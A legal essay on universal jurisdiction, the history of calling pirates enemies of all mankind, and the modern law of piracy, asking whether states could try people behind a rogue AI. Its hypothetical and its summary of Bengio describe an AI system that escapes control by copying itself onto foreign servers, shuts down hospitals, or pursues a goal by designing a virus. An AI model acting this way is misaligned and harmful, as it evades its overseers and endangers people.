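# Universal jurisdiction and the enemy of all mankind, from piracy to rogue AI

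## What universal jurisdiction is and how it differs from ordinary jurisdiction

Universal jurisdiction is a state's power to try a crime committed outside its territory, by and against foreigners. Piracy is the oldest case. Under the law of nations, a pirate was *hostis humani generis*, Latin for "enemy of mankind", and any state that caught one could try him. Courts and treaties have since extended the power to a few other crimes, including genocide, war crimes and torture. Artificial intelligence raises the question of whether a state could also try the people behind an AI system that escapes control and does harm across borders, even if the state has no link to the events.

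In a hypothetical case, a company in Canada builds an AI system that copies itself onto rented servers in Brazil. From there it shuts down hospitals in Kenya, and several patients die, including a Norwegian tourist. The engineer who switched off the system's safeguards is an Indian citizen, and a year later she goes on holiday to Portugal. Canada, Brazil, Kenya, India and perhaps Norway each have ordinary grounds to put her on trial, but Portugal, where she is now, has none.

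### Three powers

Jurisdiction consists of three powers. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) quotes their definitions from the *Restatement (Fourth)* of US foreign relations law, a summary that the American Law Institute published in 2018. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to apply law to them, chiefly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel people to comply. Portugal would use the first power when its parliament made the engineer's conduct a crime, the second when a Lisbon court tried her, and the third when police stopped her at the airport.

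Ryngaert notes that some British writers treat adjudication as a kind of enforcement rather than a separate category. He considers the category superfluous in criminal cases, where he regards the suspect's presence and extradition as matters of fair trial and of cooperation between states. It is still useful for understanding a prosecution, because a state can have the right statute and a willing court but no way to bring the suspect before it.

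A case about a shipping accident is the classic authority on how the rules for these powers differ. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, outside any state's territory, and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* continued to Constantinople, where Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

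The court's 1927 judgment is strict about enforcement. Unless custom or a treaty allows it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory. The rule follows from the independence of states, because foreign police who make an arrest take over a job that belongs to the local government. Turkey could arrest Demons because he had come ashore in Turkey, but it could not have sent officers to fetch him from Marseille. The court applied similar reasoning at sea. If a warship had come upon the collision, sending an officer aboard the foreign vessel even to take evidence would have broken international law. A state that wants a suspect who is abroad therefore has to ask the other state to hand her over, usually through the formal process of extradition.

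The court took nearly the opposite position on whether a state may make law for events abroad and try them at home. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution, and Turkey answered that it could prosecute as long as it broke no rule. The court sided with Turkey, holding that states have wide discretion to extend their laws and their courts' jurisdiction to acts abroad, except where a specific rule prohibits it. It accepted that criminal law might require a stricter starting point but did not decide the question, because even then someone would have to prove that the restriction existed.

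The *Restatement (Fourth)*, by contrast, says that customary international law permits a state to make law for a matter if there is a "genuine connection" between the two. Under the *Lotus* approach, a government that objects to a trial based on universal jurisdiction has to find a rule against it, whereas under the *Restatement* the government holding the trial has to find a legal basis for it. The two approaches may give the same result for long-established crimes. But the choice between them could decide the case for a crime that no treaty or court has yet recognized as subject to universal jurisdiction, which would include any offence specific to AI.

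### The ordinary grounds

The most familiar connection is territory. A state may punish acts that begin on its soil or take effect there. Canada could try the engineer because she switched off the safeguards there, and Kenya could because the hospitals failed there. The *Lotus* judgment rests on effects. The court treated a ship as territory of the state whose flag it flies, so a mistake on the bridge of a French ship that caused harm aboard a Turkish one had taken effect in Turkey. The judges knew of no government that had protested when foreign courts reasoned this way.

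American restatements of the law add a threshold. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, from 1987, covers conduct abroad that has, or is intended to have, a "substantial" effect within the country. The text of its successor, as reproduced in a casebook on H2O, an online library of legal teaching materials, uses the same word. It is unsettled how weak a territorial link can be and still count. Ryngaert asks whether a payment in dollars is sufficiently connected to the United States merely because it clears through an American bank account. An AI system that only routed its traffic through a country, or left a dormant copy on a server there for an hour, would raise the same question.

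Jurisdiction based on the offender's nationality is simpler. A state may apply its laws to its citizens wherever they go, so India could try the engineer for what she did in Canada.

Jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality is far more controversial. In the *Lotus* case, France maintained that no state may try a foreigner for an act abroad solely because one of its nationals was the victim. The court did not rule on this argument, since it could decide the case on territory. The *Restatement (Third)* does not list the victim's nationality as a basis for jurisdiction. Many states have since accepted it for torture and terrorism, partly because treaties provide for it, but remain wary of it for other crimes. Norway's claim over the death of its tourist would therefore depend a good deal on what crime it charged.

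The last ground protects the state itself. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, from the *Lotus* case, describes it as covering offences that foreigners commit abroad against a state's security or credit. The standard example is a foreigner who forges a country's banknotes abroad.

Several states can have valid claims to jurisdiction over the same crime. The Permanent Court of International Justice cited the case of John Anderson, a British seaman who had killed someone aboard an American ship. Britain refused to extradite him but did not dispute that the United States also had jurisdiction. If an AI system did serious damage in thirty countries, all thirty would have a territorial claim. Universal jurisdiction would matter only if none of them could get hold of the suspect or none was willing to act.

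### Universal jurisdiction and its neighbours

Universal jurisdiction is usually defined as criminal jurisdiction "based solely on the nature of the crime", the wording used in *The Princeton Principles on Universal Jurisdiction* (2001), a non-binding set of proposals from Princeton University Program in Law and Public Affairs. It does not depend on where the crime took place, the nationality of the offender or victim, or any other connection to the prosecuting state. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *UNGA Sixth Committee Advances Discussion of Universal Jurisdiction* (2014), a United Nations working group identified much the same two elements: the nature of the crime justifies the jurisdiction, and the state needs none of the links that the traditional grounds require. The *Restatement (Fourth)* treats the shared concern of all states in suppressing certain offences as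 a genuine connection in itself.

Universal jurisdiction depends on the nature of the crime, because the prosecuting state has no other link to it, and seriousness alone is not enough. Drug trafficking is grave, organised and international, yet a casebook on H2O, citing the 2021 US appeals case *United States v. Aybar-Ulloa*, places it outside universal jurisdiction. Harm from an AI system therefore would not qualify simply because it is terrible and crosses borders.

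Universal jurisdiction lets a state make a law against the conduct and try the accused, but it doesn't let the state's police make arrests in another country. Portugal still could not arrest the engineer in Toronto. Under the Princeton Principles, a state could try only a person who is present before its court. It could also cite universal jurisdiction when requesting extradition, but only after establishing a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to call for an answer.

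Governments have argued for years about what universal jurisdiction covers. The General Assembly put the topic on the agenda of its 64th session, which opened in 2009, after Tanzania requested it on behalf of the African states, according to the United Nations' *The scope and application of the principle of universal jurisdiction*. For the 2026 session, the Assembly invited a working group to consider how universal jurisdiction differs from related concepts. Speakers addressed the Assembly's legal committee on the subject again that October, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Statement on universal jurisdiction to the UN General Assembly's Sixth Committee* (2026).

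One related concept is the duty to extradite or prosecute (*aut dedere aut judicare*). A treaty that contains it obliges a state to try a suspect found on its territory or hand the suspect to a state that will. According to United Nations records, Thailand's delegate told the legal committee in 2010 that universal jurisdiction, by contrast, is only a basis for jurisdiction and does not in itself oblige anyone to prosecute. Another delegation added the following year that the treaty duty applies only to parties to the treaty concerned. The International Law Commission's *The obligation to extradite or prosecute (aut dedere aut judicare)* (2014) found that every sectoral treaty against terrorism since 1970 includes the duty, according to the American Society of International Law.

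In practice the two often overlap. Suppose Portugal had joined a treaty of this kind covering the engineer's conduct. If it declined to extradite her, it would have to submit the case to its own prosecutors, which would require a law giving its courts power over an offence with no Portuguese link. Among the treaty's parties, the result closely resembles universal jurisdiction, but Portugal would need another legal basis to justify its jurisdiction to a country outside the treaty. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect people in war, go further. ICRC's *UN General Assembly 80th session* points out that parties must search for people suspected of certain violations rather than wait for them to turn up.

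The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, but it does not have worldwide jurisdiction. According to the ICC's *The crimes*, the court can hear a case of genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes if a national of a member state committed the crime, if it happened on a member's territory, or if the state concerned has accepted the court's jurisdiction. The other route is a referral by the UN Security Council, which has referred the situations in Darfur and Libya. Aggression has narrower rules.

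The International Criminal Court (ICC) can get jurisdiction by consent, when states that could have tried a crime themselves, because it happened on their territory or one of their nationals committed it, let the court try it instead. The UN Security Council can also refer a case without the consent of the state concerned, but its authority to do so comes from a treaty, the UN Charter. A national court using universal jurisdiction needs neither ICC membership nor a referral. The ICC is also meant to take cases only when states are unwilling or unable to pursue them genuinely, and it depends on governments for arrests because it has no police.

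Official descriptions sometimes confuse universal jurisdiction with the jurisdiction of international courts. The Federal Judicial Center's *Universal Jurisdiction*, from the research agency of the US federal courts, describes international tribunals as exercising universal jurisdiction and includes the case that The Gambia brought against Myanmar in 2019. That case is a dispute between two states under the Genocide Convention, and no individual is on trial. The distinction matters in practice for AI because adding a crime to the ICC's list would require amending its treaty, and even a successful amendment would not by itself authorize a court in Lisbon to try a visitor for that crime.

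### Custom and treaty

A new power to try foreigners for acts abroad could come from a treaty or from customary international law. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Customary international law consists of the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. States do many things out of habit or courtesy, so even a widespread practice creates no rule without the belief that it is law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*.

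The *Lotus* case shows how a court tests for custom. France claimed that, by custom, only the state whose flag a ship flies may prosecute what happens on board. The judges reviewed scholars' writings, national and international court decisions, and treaties, and found that they did not conclusively prove the rule. Governments later changed the result by treaty. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas, and later the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, leave prosecutions over collisions to the flag state or the state of the accused's nationality.

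Treaties are quicker to make and clearer than customary law, but a state that fears prosecutions can decline to join. Custom binds nearly every state, but it usually takes a long time to form and even longer to prove. As Ryngaert reads the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a connection that no classic ground covers could become a lawful basis for jurisdiction if states came to act on it and regard it as law.

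### Rogue AI, operator, host and enabler

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. He wrote that someone might build one on purpose, out of hatred or in a psychotic episode, or that one might arise by accident. An army or a company might give a system more autonomy to gain an advantage, and the system might then adopt a harmful goal while pursuing the one people set for it. His example is a system told to fix climate change that designs a virus to reduce the human population.

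Bengio's definition suits a warning about what might be built, but criminal courts mostly deal with what someone has done. A narrower working definition is therefore more useful here: a rogue AI is an AI system that acts harmfully outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it. Unlike Bengio's definition, this one requires the system to have acted, not just to be capable of acting. It also requires loss of control, but the harm need not be catastrophic, so the harm to the Kenyan hospitals counts. A system that carries out a mass killer's orders may well fit Bengio's definition, but under the working definition it becomes rogue only when the killer can no longer stop it. Until then it is a weapon, and the killer is in the same position as anyone else who uses one.

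People and companies can have three roles in relation to such a system. An operator develops, deploys or runs it. A host owns computers or storage that keep it running. An enabler is anyone else who knowingly helps it, for example with money, access or shelter from the law. Only the definition of an enabler requires knowledge. The Brazilian server firm in the invented case is therefore a host from the moment the first copy arrives, even if it believes it has rented space to an ordinary customer. If it learns the truth and leaves the machines on, it is still a host, but a prosecutor could then prove that it knew.

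## How pirates came to be called enemies of all mankind

Lawyers usually credit the phrase *hostis humani generis* to the Roman statesman Cicero, but his wording was slightly different and he was not discussing courts. Alcaide Fernández's handbook chapter *Hostes humani generis* (2012) also calls it Cicero's definition, and notes that the phrase appears in no treaty. Its meaning has therefore depended on the scholars and judges who have used it, for quite different purposes.

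### Cicero's two claims

Cicero wrote *De officiis* (On Duties) in 44 BC as a long letter to his son, a student in Athens. Pirates come up in a discussion of promises. Cicero's model of good faith is Regulus, a Roman general whom the Carthaginians captured and then released on his oath to return. Regulus went back to Carthage, where his captors tortured him to death. Cicero argued that the oath bound him because Carthage was a legitimate, declared enemy, and Rome shared a body of law with such enemies.

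Cicero thought that a captive who promises pirates a ransom for his life and then fails to pay commits no fraud, even if he swore an oath. He reasoned that a pirate is not a lawful enemy but *communis hostis omnium*, "the common foe of all the world" in the 1913 translation that Project Gutenberg reproduces.

The philosopher David Luban, in *The Enemy of All Humanity* (2018), finds two separate claims here: that the pirate is everybody's enemy, and that no promise to him binds. The first has a simple explanation, given by the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone: a pirate declares war on all mankind, so all mankind must declare war on him. But this does not support the second claim, because being at war with someone does not cancel promises to him. Cicero himself held that oaths to a wartime enemy often bind, and without that rule nobody could make a truce. The second claim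 also puts captives at risk, because pirates who know that a promise of ransom is worthless have little reason to spare them.

### Why a pirate was worse than a highwayman

Luban therefore looks for something that would make a pirate worse than a robber on land. He rules out cruelty because brigands were just as cruel, especially where governments were weak. He also rules out the danger of violence at sea, where victims cannot run away, because people cannot escape some crimes on land either, and ancient pirates also raided coastal towns and held hostages ashore.

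Pirates had companions and friendly home ports, and whole communities lived by piracy. This counts against another possible explanation of the name, that the pirate cuts himself off from all human society. Luban concludes that "enemy of all" was never literally true. At most, pirates were the enemies of everyone outside pirate society.

Law books usually give the open sea as the explanation. No state owns it, so no local government has the first claim to punish a robbery there. Luban accepts that this helps to explain why any state may try a pirate. He compares it to medieval Italian cities, which allowed one another to try crimes by vagabonds, who wandered between cities much as pirates wandered the sea. But a rule about who may punish a pirate does not explain why a captive may break a promise to one.

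Luban also considers the threat to trade, which some writers have treated as a threat to civilization or to Roman power. He rejects this explanation for the same reason he rejects cruelty, since brigands robbed merchants too.

Luban prefers the explanation that pirates insult state authority. A highwayman defies only the state whose roads he robs, but a pirate attacks the ships and coasts of all states, and so shows contempt for state authority as such. Luban calls this "generalized lèse-majesté", after the old offence of insulting a sovereign. To people who revere authority, dealing with a pirate in good faith would mean overlooking an intolerable insult. This would account for both of Cicero's claims, and it fits Cicero's criticism of his political ally, the general Pompey, for offering pirates clemency if they surrendered. On this account, though, the pirate is the enemy of all states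 and not necessarily of all people.

The legal historian Marc de Wilde doubts that Cicero thought this way. In *Enemy of All Humanity* (2018), he points out that the pirates of Cicero's time operated among Roman provinces rather than among states, and that the Romans had no abstract idea of the state as separate from its people. When Cicero prosecuted Verres, a corrupt governor of Sicily, in 70 BC, he called the pirate the common enemy of all nations and peoples. The Digest, the emperor Justinian's collection of Roman legal opinions, also puts bandits on land in the same class as pirates, so it does not treat piracy as a special offence.

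These are good objections to Luban's theory as an account of Cicero, though Luban offers it only as the most plausible reading and admits that Cicero may have meant something else. The theory is more convincing for the sixteenth century onwards, when jurists were writing for rulers who claimed the right to decide who could use force at sea.

### From Bartolus to Blackstone

Roman and early Christian writers used the phrase "enemy of the human race" for figures other than pirates. Pliny the Elder applied it to the emperor Nero. Pope Gregory the Great, who died in 604, applied it to the devil, and medieval theologians followed him.

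Bartolus of Saxoferrato, who wrote commentaries on the Digest in fourteenth-century Italy, was apparently the jurist who attached the phrase "enemy of the human race" to pirates. Luban and the historian Louis Sicking both credit him with adapting it from Cicero's "enemy of all". De Wilde quotes different words from the same part of the commentary, which equate pirates with "enemies of faith and of the Prince" and allow anyone to take their property with impunity, so it is hard to tell how much the new phrase mattered to Bartolus.

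The change of wording mattered later. Cicero's pirate is the enemy of each person separately, because he might rob any of them, whereas an enemy of the human race has wronged humanity as a single body. Luban thinks Bartolus may have meant no more than Cicero did, but later writers could read much more into the phrase.

Bartolus's view differed from the ordinary practice of his time. According to *‘God’s Friend, the Whole World’s Enemy’* (Sicking, 2018), robbery at sea was often not a crime for most of the Middle Ages. A thirteenth-century Catalan collection of sea law let the skipper and merchants of a trading ship decide together to attack an enemy vessel and share the loot. English and French chroniclers used "pirate" as a neutral word until about 1350, and victims usually sued for compensation. Trading cities seem to have been the first to treat pirates as criminals. German merchants wrote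 of "God's friend and all the world's enemy" in a letter of 1398, and records of executions for piracy in Hamburg begin in 1400.

In *The ideological origins of piracy in international legal thought* (2018), the legal scholar Tor Krever also rejects the idea of a continuous tradition from antiquity. He traces the modern image of the pirate to religious origins in the long sixteenth century. In *Pirates in the Legal Imagination*, he argues that Christian Europeans took the title "enemy of all mankind", long used for the devil, and applied it to the Muslim pirates of the North African coast, whom they saw as the vanguard of the Ottoman Empire. Spaniards then saw Protestant raiders such as Francis Drake in much the same way.

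Jurists of the period sought a test to separate pirates from lawful fighters, and Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who taught at Oxford, proposed one in 1589. He regarded the law of nations as an agreement among all nations. Pirates had broken this "treaty of all mankind", so they could not claim the protection it gave soldiers. They lacked a public cause, which only an established sovereign could supply. Gentili put rebels in the same position, which served the interests of sovereigns.

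The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius disagreed in 1625. He judged a group by why it had come together. Pirates unite to commit crimes, whereas the members of a state unite to enjoy their rights, even if the state sometimes does wrong. A pirate band could therefore become a state by taking up a different way of life, without any sovereign's permission. De Wilde suggests that Grotius may have been thinking of the Sea Beggars, Dutch rebels who became part of the new republic's forces after their Spanish rulers had treated them as pirates.

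Grotius also rejected Cicero's claim that a promise to a pirate need not be kept. He argued that pirates, as human beings, share in natural law, which makes promises to them binding. He added that keeping such promises was often the best way to end the fighting. Many readers found this shocking. The German jurist Samuel von Pufendorf replied in 1672 that a man who destroys the bonds of society has no right to benefit from them.

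Later lawyers nevertheless attributed a much harsher view to Grotius. In 1934 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, cited him as its authority for saying that a pirate "is no longer a national" of any state. Luban points out that Grotius never said this. Grotius held that any state could punish a pirate, but not that a pirate lost his nationality. Alcaide Fernández attributes to Grotius the statement that a pirate "is justiciable by any State anywhere", words that also appear in the Privy Council's report.

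The mistake matters because a pirate who keeps his nationality still has a government that can try him as its own citizen or protest if another state mistreats him. Every state can try him even if he keeps his nationality.

In *On the Humanity of the Enemy of Humanity*, a reply to his critics, Luban (2018) accepts that jurists have often misread their predecessors. He doesn't think this discredits the results, because lawyers constantly give old terms new uses, and a new use has to be judged on the reasons for it. This is a fair defence of a new rule, but it doesn't support a court that presents the rule as old.

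In England the phrase became standard legal language. The judge Edward Coke used *pirata hostis humani generis* in a treatise written in 1628, and Blackstone called piracy an offence against "the universal law of society" in 1769. Around 1700, English judges were mainly worried about trade. Sir Charles Hedges, an Admiralty judge, warned in 1696 that if people tolerated pirates, "the commerce of the world must cease". Another judge, Nicholas Trott, said soon afterwards that pirates were called enemies of mankind because they did so much damage to commerce. Luban argues, however, that trade is a poor explanation of Cicero's view of pirates.

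### The same acts under licence

For centuries, governments licensed private ships to do what pirates did. A privateer carried a letter of marque, a state licence to capture the ships of an enemy and of neutral countries that traded with it. The crew kept what they took, apart from a share for the Crown. Rules for privateering go back at least to a law of Pisa from 1298, according to Alcaide Fernández. A privateer without a commission was a pirate. He typically needed a valid commission from a single sovereign, had to post a bond, and could attack only the targets his commission covered, and only while it was in force.

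Gentili's test explains this well, because the licence gave the privateer a public cause. Luban's theory explains it too, because a captain who robs ships on a sovereign's orders does not insult state authority, and that insult is what makes a pirate worse than a highwayman. Other scholars draw a lesson from privateering about whether piracy can justify trying other crimes in any court.

In practice, a captain's status often depended on who was judging him. Sicking recalls a story by the Christian theologian Augustine in which a pirate captured by Alexander the Great tells him that they are in the same business, but that a man with one small ship is called a pirate and a man with a great fleet is called an emperor. The Spanish considered Drake a pirate, while the English considered him a hero. Genoa treated captains from the rebellious port of Savona as pirates until 1397, when a peace treaty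 between the two cities reclassified the revolt as a war and the captains as privateers.

Charles Howard, England's admiral in the late sixteenth century, sold backdated licences to pirates who had already come home with their loot. William Kidd, by contrast, had a commission to hunt pirates before he turned to piracy himself. He was hanged in London in 1701. The English government wanted to show India's Mughal emperor that it did not support pirates, because it feared for the East India Company's trade.

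Piracy increased when wars ended, because governments withdrew privateers' licences and left thousands of trained sailors without work. After the Peace of Utrecht in 1713, many former privateers began to attack ships of every nation. Alcaide Fernández says Western states returned at this point to the idea of pirates as enemies of all humanity. These states were also losing patience with privateers.

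The Declaration of Paris stated in 1856 that "Privateering is, and remains, abolished". More than fifty states joined within a few years, though the United States never did. The declaration bound only the states that had joined. If one of them captured a privateer licensed by a state outside the agreement, it still had to treat him as a prisoner of war rather than a pirate. But governments gradually stopped issuing licences. After that, as Sicking explains, international law recognized only two kinds of people who seized ships: naval forces acting for a state, and pirates. The modern definition of piracy keeps this division by covering only acts committed for private ends.

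### Vattel's poisoners and savage nations

A century before the declaration, the Swiss diplomat Emer de Vattel applied the label to criminals on land, including professional poisoners, assassins and arsonists, in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He wrote that they "violate all public security" by the nature of their crimes and their habit of committing them, and that any state that seized them could exterminate them. The German philosopher Christian Wolff had already used the label for brigands.

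None of the usual explanations for why pirates are called enemies of all mankind fits these people. A poisoner works on some state's territory, subject to its laws, and may have no quarrel with state authority. Luban thinks Vattel was responding to treachery. Professionals will kill people they have no grudge against, and their victims cannot see the danger coming, so everyone has reason to be afraid.

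Vattel then applied the label to entire peoples. He called nations that make war for pleasure, without reason or pretext, "monsters, unworthy the name of men", and gave the armies of Attila, Genghis Khan and Tamerlane as examples. He held that other nations had the right to form an alliance to punish or even exterminate them.

Elsewhere in the book, Vattel instead called individual leaders "the most cruel enemies of the human race" if they took up arms without justice and gambled with the blood of their own subjects. The difference matters because a court can try a leader for starting a war but cannot try a nation. Exterminating a nation means killing people regardless of what they did, including those who opposed the war or were too young to fight. Luban calls Vattel's proposal an invitation to genocide. The English philosopher Francis Bacon had already applied the label to whole populations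 in 1622, when he described the native peoples of the Americas as common enemies of mankind to justify their conquest.

### Outlawry and trial

Vattel conflated two very different legal consequences when he wrote of punishing or exterminating the enemies of mankind. One is outlawry, which removes a person's legal protection, so that others may kill him or seize his property without being held liable. The other is trial, where calling someone an enemy of mankind can justify letting any state's courts hear the case against him, but the prosecution must still prove the charge.

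Cicero was familiar with outlawry. As consul in 63 BC, with the Senate's authority, he declared the conspirator Catiline and his associates public enemies and had several of them executed without trial, for which he later went into exile. In 1563 the Italian jurist Pierino Belli wrote that even private persons could attack and kill pirates. One modern scholar sees the beginnings of universal jurisdiction in this passage. De Wilde disagrees, and he seems right, because Belli was mainly protecting the killer from punishment, and that protection doesn't require any court to try the pirate.

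Rulers also used outlawry against political opponents. In 1580 Philip II of Spain outlawed William of Orange, the leader of the Dutch revolt, as an enemy of the human race. In 1793 the Jacobins, a group of French revolutionaries, outlawed their opponents so that they could execute them without trial.

English piracy cases show the other use. Hedges gave his warning about commerce in a 1696 charge to a grand jury, which decided whether the accused should stand trial. His language was harsh, but he was asking the jurors to apply the law to the accused, and a court had to convict a pirate before anyone could hang him.

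Universal jurisdiction is only a power to try people. If Portugal had it over the engineer in the earlier example, a Lisbon court could try her, and she would have a lawyer and could be acquitted. If she were an outlaw, anyone could legally kill her. Luban reads even Vattel as preferring capture and trial where possible, although Vattel's words do not require it. In his reply to his critics, Luban goes further, saying that lawyers should use the label "enemy of all mankind" only in fair trials with full protection for the accused. De Wilde would prefer that they stop using it, because he thinks it tends to bring outlawry back into the courtroom.

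## How the law of piracy lets any state seize and try

The modern law of piracy relies on a list of conditions rather than the label "enemy of mankind". The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea sets out these conditions in Articles 100 to 107, which cover piracy, and Article 110, which covers the boarding of foreign ships. A state must meet them to seize or try someone as a pirate.

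Scovazzi and Treves's report *Piracy, Present Problems* (2023) traces the piracy articles to a draft that Harvard Law School published in 1932. The International Law Commission, which drafts treaties for the UN, reworked it in 1956. Governments adopted the result in a 1958 treaty and copied it almost unchanged into the 1982 convention. The report led to an Institute of International Law resolution of the same title and year, which acknowledges that the articles reflect customary international law. They therefore matter even for the United States, which never joined the convention.

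### Three cases before the treaty

In March 1819 Thomas Smith and other sailors mutinied on a privateer at the island of Margarita, off Venezuela. They seized a second privateer in the port, put to sea without a commission and robbed a Spanish ship. An American court tried Smith under a new statute that imposed death for "piracy, as defined by the law of nations". The Constitution gives Congress the power to define piracy, and the question was whether Congress could do so simply by referring to the law of nations.

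In *United States v. Smith* (1820), the Supreme Court held that Congress could rely on the law of nations to define piracy. Justice Joseph Story surveyed scholars and English judgments in a footnote many pages long and found that, despite their other disagreements, they all treated robbery at sea as piracy. He added that nations punished pirates whether they were natives or foreigners, which he took as proof that the offence came from the law of nations rather than any one country's statutes. Justice Livingston dissented because he thought Congress should spell out a crime that carried the death penalty.

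The statute is still in force in nearly the same words, and in 2010 two federal judges in Norfolk, Virginia, disagreed about what it now means. In both cases Somalis had fired on an American warship without robbing anyone. One judge dismissed the piracy charge because Story had defined piracy as robbery. The other applied the wider definition in the modern treaty, and an appeals court agreed with him in 2012.

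In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the American judge John Bassett Moore wrote that no nation has the right or duty to police the high seas, so a pirate loses the protection of his flag and any nation may capture and punish him in the interest of all. Moore called the pirate an outlaw, but the power he described was a power to punish. He raised piracy as a contrast to Turkey's claim to try foreigners for harming Turks abroad, and he dissented because he rejected that claim. He also warned that many countries' statutes use the word "piracy" for other offences, and that this does not entitle every state to try them.

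The Privy Council held in *In re Piracy Jure Gentium* (1934) that a frustrated attempt at piratical robbery is equally piracy. On 4 January 1931, armed men in two Chinese junks chased and attacked a Chinese cargo junk on the high seas. Two steamships came to its defence, and a British warship took charge of the attackers. They had stolen nothing, and a Hong Kong jury convicted them subject to the question of whether piracy requires a robbery. The Hong Kong court decided that it does, and the men went free. The British government then put the question to the Privy Council, whose judges observed that, on the Hong Kong court's view, armed men could kill everybody on board a ship and not be pirates unless they also stole "an article worth sixpence". The attackers and the ships were all Chinese, so Britain's only connection with the crime was that its navy had made the arrests.

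### What counts as piracy

Article 101 requires an illegal act of violence or detention, or an act of depredation, which means plundering or destroying property. The usual motive is robbery, but the International Law Commission noted in 1956 that acts motivated by hatred or revenge can also be piracy. Scovazzi and Treves think that even stealing cargo unnoticed qualifies if the thieves board from their own boat, but that cheating passengers at cards does not.

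The law of piracy does not extend to other crimes, however grave. In 1986 Italian finance police seized the *Fidelio*, a Honduran-flagged ship, on the high seas and found nearly six tonnes of cannabis resin. None of the crew was Italian. The prosecutor argued that drug traffickers on this scale were more dangerous to society than pirates, so Italy should have the same jurisdiction over them. Three Italian courts rejected the argument, the last in 1993. They accepted that the police could stop the ship on suspicion of piracy, but once the suspicion proved wrong, Italy had no jurisdiction over the crew and had to release them.

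Article 101 does not mention attempts. Britain proposed including attempts in 1958, citing the Privy Council's decision, but lost the vote 22 to 13, with 17 abstentions. The omission probably makes little practical difference, because people who set out to attack ships are already taking part in the operation of a pirate ship, which Article 101 also treats as piracy.

The act must also be "for private ends". This phrase excludes acts that a state commits or authorises. Under Article 102, a warship can become a pirate ship only if its crew mutinies and then attacks others. Lawyers disagree about whether the phrase also excludes attacks by private people with political aims. The commentary to the Harvard draft excluded all attacks for political ends, including those by revolutionary groups that no government recognised. On the competing view, any end is private unless the person acts for a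 state.

Two courts have taken the second view against environmental campaigners. Belgium's highest court did so in 1986, after Greenpeace activists had boarded and damaged two ships to stop them dumping waste at sea. An American appeals court did the same in 2013, after the group Sea Shepherd had rammed Japanese whaling ships and thrown glass containers of acid at them. In both cases the victims sought an order to stop the attacks and nobody was on trial for piracy, so the rulings are weaker authority for a criminal court. Scovazzi and Treves nevertheless prefer this reading, because otherwise anyone with a cause could use violence at sea without being a pirate. They exclude peaceful protest, whatever its purpose, because it involves no violence.

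Piracy on the high seas also requires two vessels, so people who hijack the ship they are already on are not pirates. In 1985 members of the Palestine Liberation Front boarded the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in port, hijacked it off Egypt and murdered a passenger. Italian courts convicted some of them of crimes other than piracy. Governments responded with a 1988 treaty on the safety of navigation, which covers such hijackings and obliges its members to extradite or prosecute suspects. A fixed structure does not count as a second vessel. Russia dropped piracy charges against thirty people from a Greenpeace protest at an Arctic oil platform because the platform was not a ship, and charged them with hooliganism instead.

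The last condition is that the attack take place on the high seas or in a state's exclusive economic zone, the belt of water up to 200 nautical miles from shore where the coastal state controls fishing and other resources. In the territorial sea, normally the first twelve miles, the same attack is "armed robbery at sea" rather than piracy, and punishing it is up to the coastal state.

Article 101 also covers attacks in any other "place outside the jurisdiction of any State", where the victim need not be on a ship. The International Law Commission was thinking mainly of islands that no state owned. The only such land left on Earth is in Antarctica, though Scovazzi and Treves mention the Moon and outer space as remote possibilities.

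The requirement that the attackers be the "crew or the passengers" of a private ship or aircraft raises a newer difficulty, because a drone may have nobody on board. Scovazzi and Treves would count the people who operate it remotely as its crew, and they drafted a clause that applies Article 101 to both autonomous and remotely operated craft. The argument is good when someone steers the craft during the attack, but much weaker when the craft chooses its own targets, because then nobody is doing the work of a crew.

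### Pirate ships and stateless ships

Article 103 makes a ship a pirate ship if the people in "dominant control" intend to use it for piracy, even if they have not yet attacked anyone. A ship that has already been used for piracy remains a pirate ship for as long as the guilty people control it, even if they have decided to give up piracy. The test is who actually controls the ship, so a registered owner's innocence does not protect a trawler that armed men have taken over and use to hunt tankers.

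A pirate ship, like a pirate, can keep its nationality. Under Article 104, the ship loses it only if the flag state's law revokes it. Even if the ship keeps its nationality, the flag state cannot require other states to leave it alone.

A stateless ship is one that no state has registered, and its crew may only have neglected the paperwork. The convention also allows other states to treat a ship as stateless if it sails under two or more flags and switches between them for convenience. Article 110 lets a warship board a vessel if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it is stateless, just as it does on suspicion of piracy.

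Article 105 lets a state that has boarded a pirate ship arrest the people on it and try them, but the convention gives no such power over people on a ship that is merely stateless. American courts have held that any state may apply its laws to a stateless ship, since there is no flag state to object, and US prosecutors use this rule against drug smugglers. Other lawyers reply that the people on board still have nationalities, and that a state needs some link to them or to their conduct before it can try them. The *Fidelio*'s crew escaped under either view, because their ship had a flag and they were not pirates.

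### Who may board, seize and try

A warship must normally leave foreign ships on the high seas alone. But if it has reasonable grounds for suspicion under Article 110, it may send an officer to check a ship's papers, and if the suspicion remains, it may search further. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify the boarding, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss. Article 106 makes a state liable for a seizure without adequate grounds.

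Article 107 limits seizure to warships, military aircraft and other clearly marked government craft authorized to carry it out. This excludes private pirate-hunters, but a merchant crew may still defend itself and, if it overpowers its attackers, hand them over to a warship.

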